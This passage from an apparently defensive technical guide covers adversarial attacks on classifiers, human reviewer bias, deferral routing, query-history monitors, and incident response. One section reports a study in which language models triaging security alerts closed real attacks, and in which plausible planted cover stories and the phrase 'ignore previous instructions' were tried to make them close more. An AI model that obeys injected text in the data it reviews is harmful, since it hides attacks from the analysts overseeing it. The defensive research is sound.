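Reviewers can find it hard to ignore a label after seeing it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

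Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an experiment with nine readers and 20 brain scans. When the software marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of readings as unremarkable, down from 63.3%. The share for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each group contributed only 30 such readings, so this is weak evidence that very experienced readers are immune to the software's false marks.

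A warning beside the label may not stop users from following a wrong label. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites work on chest radiographs in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

A more alarming warning could also make people reject correct labels. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice that was right 75% of the time, presented in several ways. The presentation changed how often they followed the advice, but not how well they distinguished correct advice from wrong advice. Between two of the presentations, each percentage-point increase in how often participants followed correct advice came with a 0.88-point decrease in how often they rejected wrong advice.

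A classifier's output can also influence a reviewer's action without changing their diagnosis. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation, trainee radiologists saw misleading AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases that they categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. Reviewers should therefore write down both their finding and their intended action before they see the label.

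### Whether to show the label at all

Hiding the label permanently also has a cost, because most flagged inputs are ordinary and their labels are usually right. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants first interpreted a radiograph themselves and then saw the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. If q is the share of labels that are right, showing the label improves average accuracy when

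$$13.4\,q > 4.8\,(1-q) \quad\text{or}\quad q > 26\%$$

Students gained 13.0 points from correct feedback and lost 9.6 from wrong feedback, so for them q would have to exceed about 42%.

On a normal day at the payment service, 99.7% of flags are false and most of the labels are right, so a reviewer would probably benefit from seeing the label after making a first judgement. In the hour of the attack, 68% of flags are correct, so at most about 32% of the labels are right. Seeing the label would then barely help an average participant and would make a student perform worse. The figures on how labels affect people come from radiography, so they are only a rough guide elsewhere. The calculation also counts all errors equally, but missed attacks usually do more harm than false alarms, which is a reason to hide the label sooner.

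Some reviewers should not see the label even afterwards. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, people who saw no AI suggestions made fewer errors on the questions the AI got wrong. When shown only the AI's label, tutors got 66.0% of these questions wrong and online participants got 75.5% wrong. For cases where an error would do the most harm, a service could have a second reviewer work without the label.

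Recording the first judgement also lets the operator measure the label's influence. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as changing a correct first decision to follow wrong advice. If the reviewer sees the label from the start and agrees with it, nobody can tell whether they relied on it or reached the same conclusion themselves.

A reviewer may become more confident after seeing the label without having found new evidence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reread mammograms with AI output. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

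### Staying alert when nearly every flag is false

At the payment service, about one flag in 361 is a real attack. A reviewer who handles 240 flags in an eight-hour shift therefore sees an attack on about half of their shifts. Someone who approved every flagged payment without looking would be right 99.7% of the time. Reviewers are unlikely to stay fully attentive under these conditions.

The reading experiments don't measure this loss of attention, because they contained far more fakes or errors than a real service would. Dratsch and colleagues used wrong suggestions in 30% of the later cases, and 80% of the images in the chest radiograph study were synthetic. Wang and colleagues warn that such a high share may have changed how vigilant their readers were. The mix of images also seemed to matter in the mammogram study, where one radiologist recognised 60% of the real images in a set without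 fakes, then 94% in a set that was half fake, although practice may explain part of the improvement.

Reviewers' tiredness adds to the problem. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) points out that the usual rules for passing cases to people keep the same threshold throughout a session, as if reviewers gave the last case as much attention as the first. It proposes a rule based on both the difficulty of the case and how much work the reviewer has already done.

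A simpler option is for the operator to limit the length of shifts and mix in test cases with known answers. Adding 12 known attacks to a shift of 240 flags would raise the share of attacks from 0.28% to about 5% and add 24 minutes of reviewing. After 20 such shifts, the operator could also use the 240 test results to estimate how often reviewers miss attacks. The test cases have to resemble real attacks, or reviewers will learn to recognise them as tests.

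### From 150 reviewers to about 23

At two minutes each, checking the payment service's 36,100 daily flags takes about 1,200 hours, or 150 reviewers working eight-hour days without breaks. If the service runs every day of the year and each reviewer works 220 days, it has to employ about 250 reviewers.

Ranking the flagged payments by potential harm reduces this number. Suppose the largest tenth of the flagged payments accounts for 80% of the money at risk. Reviewing only those 3,610 payments takes 120 hours, which requires 15 reviewers. The service can hold the remaining 32,490 for an hour, but a delay stops fewer attacks than a telephone call does.

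Reviewers can find attacks the service misses by checking a random sample of the smaller payments. Checking 500 a day takes about 17 hours of work, enough to occupy roughly two reviewers. If 0.28% of these payments are attacks, the reviewers will find only one or two a day, so they will need weeks to estimate the share. But they would quickly notice a large increase.

Sampling matters even more if the system learns from its reviewers. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that decides which of a language model's cases to send to busy experts and gets feedback only on those it sends. A flagging system likewise gets no feedback on attacks it doesn't send for review, so the sample should include some unflagged inputs.

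Deferring to experts doesn't always save work. If the first reviewers passed on 5% of all 36,100 flags and an expert needed 15 minutes for each, the service would need about 56 experts in addition to the first reviewers. If the same rule applied only to the 3,610 largest payments, about 180 cases a day would go to experts, which six experts could handle. The service would then need about 23 people a day instead of 150.

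Another option is to raise the detector's threshold until the available staff can review every flagged input. Ngan and Grother describe a passport agency that sets its threshold to keep the number of false detections within its daily review capacity. But an adversarial input that falls below the threshold goes through without even a delay.

### When the attacker chooses the expert

Many systems decide automatically who should handle a case. In research on learning to defer, a model called a router sends each input either to a classifier or to one of several experts. It learns from past cases which is likely to do best.

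The expert should usually add evidence, not just replace the classifier. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) illustrates this with a label that depends on two yes-or-no facts. The classifier has one fact, perhaps from a patient's vital signs, and the expert learns the other by talking to the patient. If all four combinations of facts are equally likely, the classifier and the expert are each right only half the time alone, and so is any router that picks one of them. Together, they can always find the right label. However, a flag puts the classifier's fact in doubt, so the expert may need to measure it again.

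Attackers can also target the router itself. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) altered pictures so that a router sent them to the wrong place. An attacker might do this to overload one expert, reach the weakest one, or send paid work to an accomplice.

In the main test, the router chose between a classifier and three simulated experts on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. The attack changed who received each picture, but not the answers that the classifier and experts gave. This reduced the system's accuracy from 72.8% to 17.2%. When the attack sent pictures to a deliberately weak expert, accuracy fell to 13.4%.

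The proposed defence, SARD, penalises a router during training if a small change to the input can greatly change its scores. In simplified form, it minimises

$$\text{routing error} + \nu \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \lVert \Delta(x') - \Delta(x) \rVert$$

where Δ lists how far one option's score lies above or below the others, and ν sets the weight of the penalty. With SARD, accuracy was 67.0% on unaltered pictures, 49.8% under the general attack and 64.8% under the attack that aimed for the weak expert.

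The defence therefore lowers accuracy by 5.8 percentage points on ordinary inputs and raises it by 32.6 under the general attack. If every error counts equally, it is worth using only when more than about 15% of inputs are adversarial. An operator who faces rarer but more harmful attacks might still prefer it. Montreuil and colleagues didn't test it with real experts, who get tired and have backlogs. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists later work on attack-resistant systems that learn to classify and defer at the same time, and on deferral within a budget.

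A simpler protection is to base part of the rule on facts that the attacker can't change by altering the image. For example, the payment service could send every flagged payment above $10,000 to an expert, whatever the router recommends.

### Alerts that a model should not close

An operator may also want a language model to close the obvious false alarms before anyone reads them. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this on computer-security alerts in a simulated company with 200 employees. These alerts come from system logs rather than flagged images, but in both cases the attacker controls some of what the reviewing model reads.

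Used alone, the models reduced false alarms from about 33 a day to about 3. But they also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected (31% to 44%), so no analyst would have seen those attacks. The number of closed alerts alone would not show how many attacks were missed, because some attacks had several alerts and an analyst could still see them after one was closed.

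Attackers could make this worse with a plausible cover story, such as a note that a debugger was "authorized by the SRE team" (the engineers who keep the systems running). Crude instructions such as "ignore previous instructions" rarely worked. An attacker who saw only the model's verdicts and could try eight times got the smaller model to close 56% of the attacks it hadn't already closed by itself.

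Canale therefore limited what the model could decide. Rare, severe signals and alerts with a risk score of at least 0.9 went straight to analysts. The model could close other alerts only if its reported confidence was at least 0.9. In three simulations, the earlier stages detected 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's output, and the model kept none of the other 25 from them. False alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

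Even with no losses in 25 cases, the true loss rate could still be about 11%, and in three new simulations the model hid four attacks. The complete system also detected only 14 of 81 attacks of types not used to tune its rules. The simulated company suffered dozens of attacks a day, far more than a real company of its size, so a much larger share of the alerts that analysts see at a real company would be false alarms.

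For the payment service, a similar policy would stop a model from closing flags on large payments or on inputs that resemble a confirmed attack. The model also shouldn't close a flag because of the sender's written explanation unless someone has checked that explanation against an independent record. The policy can't rely only on the model's stated confidence. Canale's fine-tuned models gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, including the wrong ones, so the confidence limit blocked nothing.

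## Stopping the attack, repairing the system and testing the response

When a reviewer confirms that a flagged input was an attack, the operator has dealt with only that input, and the attacker can send another. An attacker who can't see inside the model usually needs many attempts before one works. The service's logs contain those attempts, so searching them is often the best way to find the attacker.

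### Searching the query history

Such an attacker starts with a picture, changes it slightly, sends it to the classifier and uses the answer to choose the next change. Published attacks take from several hundred to several hundred thousand queries (requests to the classifier), and most of the pictures are nearly identical. Each picture may look harmless alone, but ordinary users rarely send hundreds of near-copies.

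Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a monitor that looks for this pattern. "Stateful" means that it remembers earlier queries. It works separately for each account:

1. A small neural network, the encoder, reduces every picture to 256 numbers. Its training teaches it to give similar numbers to a picture and to a rotated, cropped or brightened copy.
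2. For each new picture, the monitor finds the 50 most similar ones in the account's history and averages their distances from it.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the monitor raises a flag. The researchers chose a threshold at which 0.1% of ordinary training pictures would set it off.
4. The service closes the account, and the attacker has to open another one to continue.

The attacker therefore needs one account for each flag. On CIFAR-10, two standard attacks succeeded every time, but the monitor flagged them 288 and 6,377 times on average. The researchers then disguised the queries to get past their own monitor. Their best attack succeeded in 76% of trials, and the monitor still flagged it 97 times.

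An attacker with only one account might try waiting for the service to delete his earlier queries. If the service keeps them for 100 hours, an attack that needs 97 waits takes more than a year. If it keeps a fixed number of queries instead, he can push the old ones out by submitting unrelated pictures. Chen and colleagues estimated that an attack using this method would cost about $1,500 at one commercial service's prices, compared with about $20 without the monitor. The higher cost might deter a vandal, but it would not deter a fraudster who expects to steal $5,000.

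*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) proposes a monitor that compares queries from all accounts with each other. It first rounds the colour values coarsely, which removes tiny changes. It then computes a hash of every run of 20 consecutive values, a code that is the same for identical runs and otherwise looks random. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,053 such runs. The monitor keeps 50 of the hashes as the picture's fingerprint and flags a new picture if more than 25 of its hashes match those of an earlier picture. Changing one value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so on average it changes less than one of the 50 hashes. A secret random value in the calculation keeps the attacker from working out which hashes will be kept.

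In tests with five attacks on four image collections, Blacklight detected every attack, usually within seven queries, although one slow attack took between 19 and 48. When the service refused to answer the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Blacklight deletes its history regularly, such as once a day, but even the fastest attack would have taken about three years if the attacker had paused after each flag until the next deletion.

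Li and colleagues also tried the earlier monitor against an attacker who keeps switching accounts. The monitor clears the history after every flag, so it flagged less than 2% of his queries, and he succeeded in 78% to 100% of cases. The comparison is a little unfair, since the earlier monitor was meant to make the attacker pay for each new account, not to block every query. But it shows that rejecting flagged queries works only if the monitor flags nearly all of the attacker's queries.

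Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) report in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that researchers have since got attacks past Blacklight and similar monitors. So although a series of matches is good evidence of an attack, finding none is only weak evidence that nobody is attacking.

Some attacks leave no such history. An attacker may prepare the input on a substitute model and send it once, or put a sticker on a road sign. An attacker who will accept any error doesn't need near-copies either. If the classifier is 92% accurate, he can expect to find a mistake after sending about 13 unrelated pictures.

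### Honest users who look like attackers

Ordinary users also send near-copies. A security camera produces thousands of similar images, and a thousand people may send the same popular picture to a moderation platform within an hour. A monitor that allows more of these cases will also miss more attacks.

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analysed this trade-off. In simplified form, suppose a monitor flags two queries when the distance between them is at most τ. Let M be the average distance between two ordinary pictures, and α the share of ordinary pairs that the monitor wrongly flags. No more than a share M/τ of the pairs can be farther apart than τ, because otherwise the average would exceed M. Therefore

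$$1-\alpha \le \frac{M}{\tau} \quad\text{or}\quad \tau \le \frac{M}{1-\alpha}$$

A limit on false flags thus limits τ, and an attacker who spaces his queries farther apart than τ escapes detection. But this limit is loose, because with α at 0.1%, τ can be slightly larger than M, while successive attack queries in the Blacklight tests were 20 to 380 times closer together than two ordinary pictures. The formula therefore doesn't show that a monitor has to miss today's attacks. In the more informative experiments by Hooda and colleagues, a higher detection rate always came with more false positives, both for Blacklight and for another monitor, PIHA, and the trade-off got worse when the attacker's queries were more spread out.

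The size of the history also matters, because a monitor that pools all accounts compares each new picture with every stored one. If the history holds a million pictures and one ordinary pair in a billion matches by accident, the monitor falsely flags about 0.1% of ordinary queries. If one pair in a million matches, the false-flag rate rises to 63%.

Lee and colleagues try to distinguish the security camera from the attacker by also checking the classifier's scores. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the scores for those queries depend on each other over time. Lee and colleagues expect the scores for a camera's images to vary independently. In their tests, this second check reduced the false positive rate to 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier monitor, and the system still caught every attack. The assumption about cameras seems doubtful when an object moves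 slowly through the picture, because the camera's scores would then change gradually too. A 6% false positive rate is also still too high for automatic penalties where attacks are rare.

Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts so that no single one stands out. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied this problem in a different attack, copying a chatbot by collecting its answers. Monitors that examined one account at a time caught almost none of the simulated campaigns. A test for groups of accounts with unusually similar interests caught the simplest campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks. But ordinary users form such groups too, for example when a class has the same homework or a company runs the same script from several accounts. When simulated honest customers tested the chatbot on a standard set of maths questions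 from 3 or 10 accounts, they set off the group test in about 80% of weeks, as often as the attackers did.

Attackers held at least 14% of the accounts in these tests. When their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low. A large service with a few dozen hostile accounts among 100,000 would be far below 2.5%.

### Rejecting, slowing and suspending

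Once a monitor has flagged a query, the service can refuse to answer it, slow down the sender or suspend the account. To compare the costs for honest users, take a service with 50,000 honest accounts that send 20 queries a day each, and a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of queries. If the false flags are independent of each other, these are the effects:

| Response | Effect on honest users |
|---|---|
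| Reject the flagged query | 1,000 queries a day get no answer |
| Slow the account for an hour | About 990 accounts a day have to wait |
| Suspend the account at the first flag | About 990 accounts a day, and 45% of all accounts within 30 days |
| Suspend after five flags in one day | Almost nobody |

Suspending a customer at the first flag is too harsh, even with a false positive rate that seems very low. Waiting for five flags weakens security only slightly, because most of the attacks on Blacklight would trigger five within about a dozen queries. In practice, though, false flags are not independent, and the owner of a security camera might trigger five in a minute. Such customers need a way to register their use in advance and to appeal quickly.

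Li and colleagues preferred rejecting flagged inputs because an honest user flagged by mistake then loses only one answer. They also considered giving suspected attackers misleading answers. This would waste an attacker's time, but an honest user flagged by mistake would unknowingly receive a wrong label, which is worse than receiving none.

Slowing down answers works only if the attacker can't avoid the limit by using more accounts. At one answer a minute per account, an attack that needs 957 queries (the median for one of the faster methods on CIFAR-10) takes 16 hours with one account and 10 minutes with 100. A monitor like Blacklight could apply the limit to all pictures that match the same fingerprint, whoever sends them. Using more accounts wouldn't help the attacker then, but someone could cause false alarms by sending slightly altered copies of an election poster just before thousands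 of people upload it. The platform would delay or reject their uploads.

The attacker can also infer from a suspension that the monitor has caught him, and roughly which query triggered it. Chen and colleagues suggested delaying the suspension by a few queries to make that query harder to identify. In their example, the delay gives him at most 10% more queries per account. That is acceptable while he is still searching for an input that works, but not when the next query could open a door or release a payment. In that case, the service can withhold the answer at once and suspend the account later.

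### The incident procedure

A confirmed attack calls for more than action against an account, since the same method may have worked before and may work again tomorrow. The following order suits most systems:

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Save the original inputs, the labels and scores, the query histories, and exact copies of the classifier, the detector and their thresholds.
2. **Limit the affected function.** Switch off or restrict the part that the attacker can misuse, and leave the rest running.
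3. **Find earlier decisions to reopen.** Look for other inputs from the same attacker or made with the same method.
4. **Repair the weakness.**
5. **Restore the function in stages.**

Preserving the evidence comes first because the other steps destroy it. The query history may be deleted automatically within a day, and after retraining nobody can check whether a stored picture would have fooled the old model. The law may also require the company to inform the authorities before it changes the system.

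The second step should be as narrow as the evidence allows. Suppose the payment service from the earlier sections learns that somebody has been passing its face check with face-swapping software. It could keep processing payments, but telephone the customer before every large one and no longer accept the face check as enough to register a new phone. If the team doesn't yet know what the attacker can do, it should start with wider restrictions and relax them as it learns more.

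### How many attacks did the detector miss?

For the third step, the service needs to know roughly how many successful attacks to look for. Suppose its reviewers confirm 30 attacks among the faces flagged in the past ten days, and that the detector flagged 60% of such attacks in tests. Then

$$\text{estimated attacks} = \frac{30}{0.6} = 50$$

The detector therefore missed about 20 attacks, though chance alone could put the true number between about 10 and 32. The 60% true positive rate is also uncertain. At 70%, the estimate falls to 13, and at 50% it rises to 30.

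If the attacker adapts to the detector, the estimate of 20 unflagged attacks is a lower bound. The 60% detection rate was probably measured on attacks by people who made no special effort to avoid this detector. An attacker who changes his method until the flags stop would be caught less often. If the detector caught only 20% of his attempts, the 30 confirmed attacks would imply 150 in total, 120 of them unflagged. The 30 may be his early failures, with the successful attempts coming later. Both numbers would be higher still if reviewers mistook some flagged attacks for honest customers.

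The estimate doesn't show which decisions were wrong. Running an improved detector over all ten million faces from those ten days would not help much, because a false positive rate of 3.6% would produce about 360,000 false alarms. It is better to start from the 30 known attacks and look for the same devices, the same receiving accounts and near-copies of the pictures. If this leaves 2,000 attempts, reviewers can check them all in about 67 hours.

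This kind of search can be much easier than discovering the attack. When Khilar started with 30% of a campaign's accounts and looked for others that behaved similarly, the search recovered 96% to 100% of them. The conditions were favourable, since the method was given the size of the campaign and used thresholds chosen with the test data, but the gain over searching without any known accounts was large.

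The service should first reopen decisions that can still do harm. A phone that the attacker registered last week still receives security codes, whereas the money from last week's payment is probably gone. A company should check which files its malware filter has added to the list of harmless programs, and a hospital should have radiologists reread the mammograms that the software marked "not suspicious" during the attack.

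### Repairs and their limits

The obvious repair is to retrain the classifier or the detector on the captured examples. Thirty examples are few, but software can produce variations of them.

Research on language models offers an encouraging precedent. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues studied filters that block attempts to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules. They took one example of each attack strategy, had a language model write many similar ones, and retrained the filter on them. This cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and of unfamiliar variants by more than 15. The weaker protection against variants matters because an attacker whose method has stopped working will look for one.

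Later tests of other systems, such as the verifier by Vashagh and Razavi-Far and Canale's alert system, found much weaker protection against attacks unlike those used in training or tuning. Neither experiment repeated the chatbot test, so they don't contradict its result, but an operator shouldn't expect a factor of 15 from other systems.

Retraining has had some success against disturbances that aren't deliberate. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, retrained a steering model on ordinary road images and artificially disturbed copies. On a real street, the new model handled rain, glare and dirt on the windscreen better than the old one, and drove about as well as the old one in normal conditions. Each model had only three runs in each condition, and the tests didn't include an attacker who could adapt to the retrained model.

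The retraining data can also contain inputs from the attack. In Khilar's tests, a campaign that grew slowly during the weeks used to set the thresholds made every monitor much less effective, because the monitors learned to treat the attack as normal. The payment service should therefore take its examples of ordinary faces from before the attack began, or check them by hand.

Replacing the classifier stops attacks that were fitted closely to the old one. But inputs that fool one model often fool another, so a replacement with the same design and training data may help little. Lowering the detector's threshold is quicker, though it causes more false alarms and pushes the attacker to adapt again.

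An independent check is usually the more lasting repair, because it still works when the classifier is wrong. The payment service could require a code from a phone that the customer registered at least a month ago, though every honest customer would have to enter one too. In other cases, the best repair is one unrelated to machine learning, such as encrypting the connection between a scanner and the classifier.

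Before restoring the function, the team should replay the captured attacks against the repaired system, along with new variations and a large sample of ordinary inputs. Even if the system stops all 30 captured attacks, it could still miss almost 10% of attacks of the same kind, and the test doesn't measure how well it stops other kinds. The service could therefore restore the face check for small payments first, run it alongside the telephone calls for a few weeks, and keep the old restrictions ready in case the attacks resume.

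### Injecting false outputs

An operator can test the response before any attack by putting a false answer directly into the connection between the classifier and the downstream system and watching what happens. This test doesn't require an adversarially altered picture.

In a simulator, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, had a car cross a street on which five other vehicles had the right of way. The car's controller received a list of their positions and looked for a safe gap. The researchers falsified this list in six ways and compared 9,661 such runs with 8,695 normal ones:

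| False information | Odds of a collision, compared with normal runs |
|---|---|
| A vehicle is missing from the list | 5.2 times |
| A whole area is invisible | 4.9 times |
| Positions are rotated | 2.5 times |
| The list contains a vehicle that doesn't exist | 2.2 times |
| The list is 0.3 or 0.6 seconds old | 1.8 times |
| Distances are too long or too short | 1.5 times, possibly by chance |

Overall, the share of runs with a collision rose from about 1% to about 4%. The result for old information suggests that adding a slow detector could be risky. The slower of the two detectors by Zhang and colleagues would cause a delay in this range if the car had to wait for it.

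These ratios probably understate the danger of each error. In half of the settings, a single random draw at the start of each run determined whether the simulator injected the error, and the chance of injection was between 1% and 50%. About four fifths of those runs therefore contained no false information but still counted as runs with injection.

It is harder to explain why the average distance to the nearest vehicle fell from 8.6 to 7.0 metres when the injection software was on, but hardly changed with the probability of an injected error. Something else may have differed between the two groups of runs. A good control would be to run the injection software with the probability set to zero.

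The simulated car had no detector and no fallback, so Nascimento and colleagues measured only what happens when nobody catches the error. To test the response as well, the tester has to inject flags along with labels. For the office gate, four cases cover most of what can go wrong:

| Injected label | Injected flag | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| An employee number for a stranger | Yes | The gate stays shut and the guard gets a message |
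| An employee number for a stranger | No | The badge check or another later control stops the stranger |
| The right employee number | Yes | The guard lets the employee in after a short delay |
| None, because the classifier has stopped | No | The gate stays shut, and people inside can still get out |

The third case is easy to forget, although it accounts for most real flags. The tests should also include a busy morning and a guard who is away from the desk, since a procedure that works once at a quiet time may fail when ten people are waiting.

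Injecting outputs doesn't test how often real inputs cause these errors, or whether the detector would flag them in time, so some tests have to start at the camera. Lambertenghi and colleagues disturbed the live sensor data of a real car at 20 km/h and found that tests on recorded data predicted its driving poorly. One image filter hardly changed the steering model's output on recordings, but with it the live car hit an obstacle after 96% of the route. Artificial raindrops changed the output on recordings eight times as much, but the car finished without trouble. Strong JPEG compression, which is also a simple way to clean suspect images, made the car steer too sharply in the bends. A team that plans to clean its inputs should therefore test the cleaning on ordinary drives too.

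### Where an improvement prevents the most harm

The results of such tests can show the operator what to improve next. Suppose a team sends 1,000 attacks through the whole system in a test, with these results:

- 600 attacks fool the classifier.
- The detector flags 90% of these, or 540, but the response fails in 20% of the flagged cases. Harm follows in 108.
- The detector misses the other 60. Later stages absorb half of these errors, so harm follows in 30.

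The total is 138 harmful cases. Without a detector, later stages would absorb half of the 600 errors, and 300 would do harm. In general, with d as the share of errors flagged, f as the share of flagged cases in which the response fails, and u as the share of unflagged errors that do harm,

$$\text{harmful cases} = 600\,\bigl(d f + (1-d)\,u\bigr)$$

| Change | Harmful cases |
|---|---|
| No detector | 300 |
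| Detector flags 90%, response fails in 20% of cases | 138 |
| Detector flags 99%, response fails in 20% | About 122 |
| Detector flags 90%, response fails in 5% | 57 |
| Detector flags 99%, response fails in 5% | About 33 |

Raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% would be a considerable technical achievement, but it would prevent only 16 harmful cases, because one in five of the additional flags leads to a failed response. Fixing the response would prevent 81 harmful cases and might require only a second guard at the gate or a message that reaches the right program.

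According to the formula, a detector does damage when f is larger than u, that is, when the response fails more often than unflagged errors cause harm. Every additional flag then raises the expected number of harmful cases. If the response failed in 60% of cases, the detector in this example would raise that number from 300 to 354. This could happen with a car that reacts to every flag by stopping in fast traffic.

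The calculation leaves out the harm that the response does to honest users, which the team has to measure with ordinary inputs. It also assumes that later stages prevent half of the unflagged errors from doing harm, whatever the attacker does. An attacker skilled enough to avoid the detector may choose errors that later stages can't stop, and if all 60 did harm, the total would be 168.

Measuring f takes many trials. Even if the response works in all 20 of 20 exercises, its failure rate could be as high as 14%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the team needs about 60 exercises without a failure. If the response is automatic, a program can run that many in an afternoon. If it depends on guards or reviewers, the team can spread the exercises over several months, and should begin a new series whenever the staff, the software or the procedure changes.
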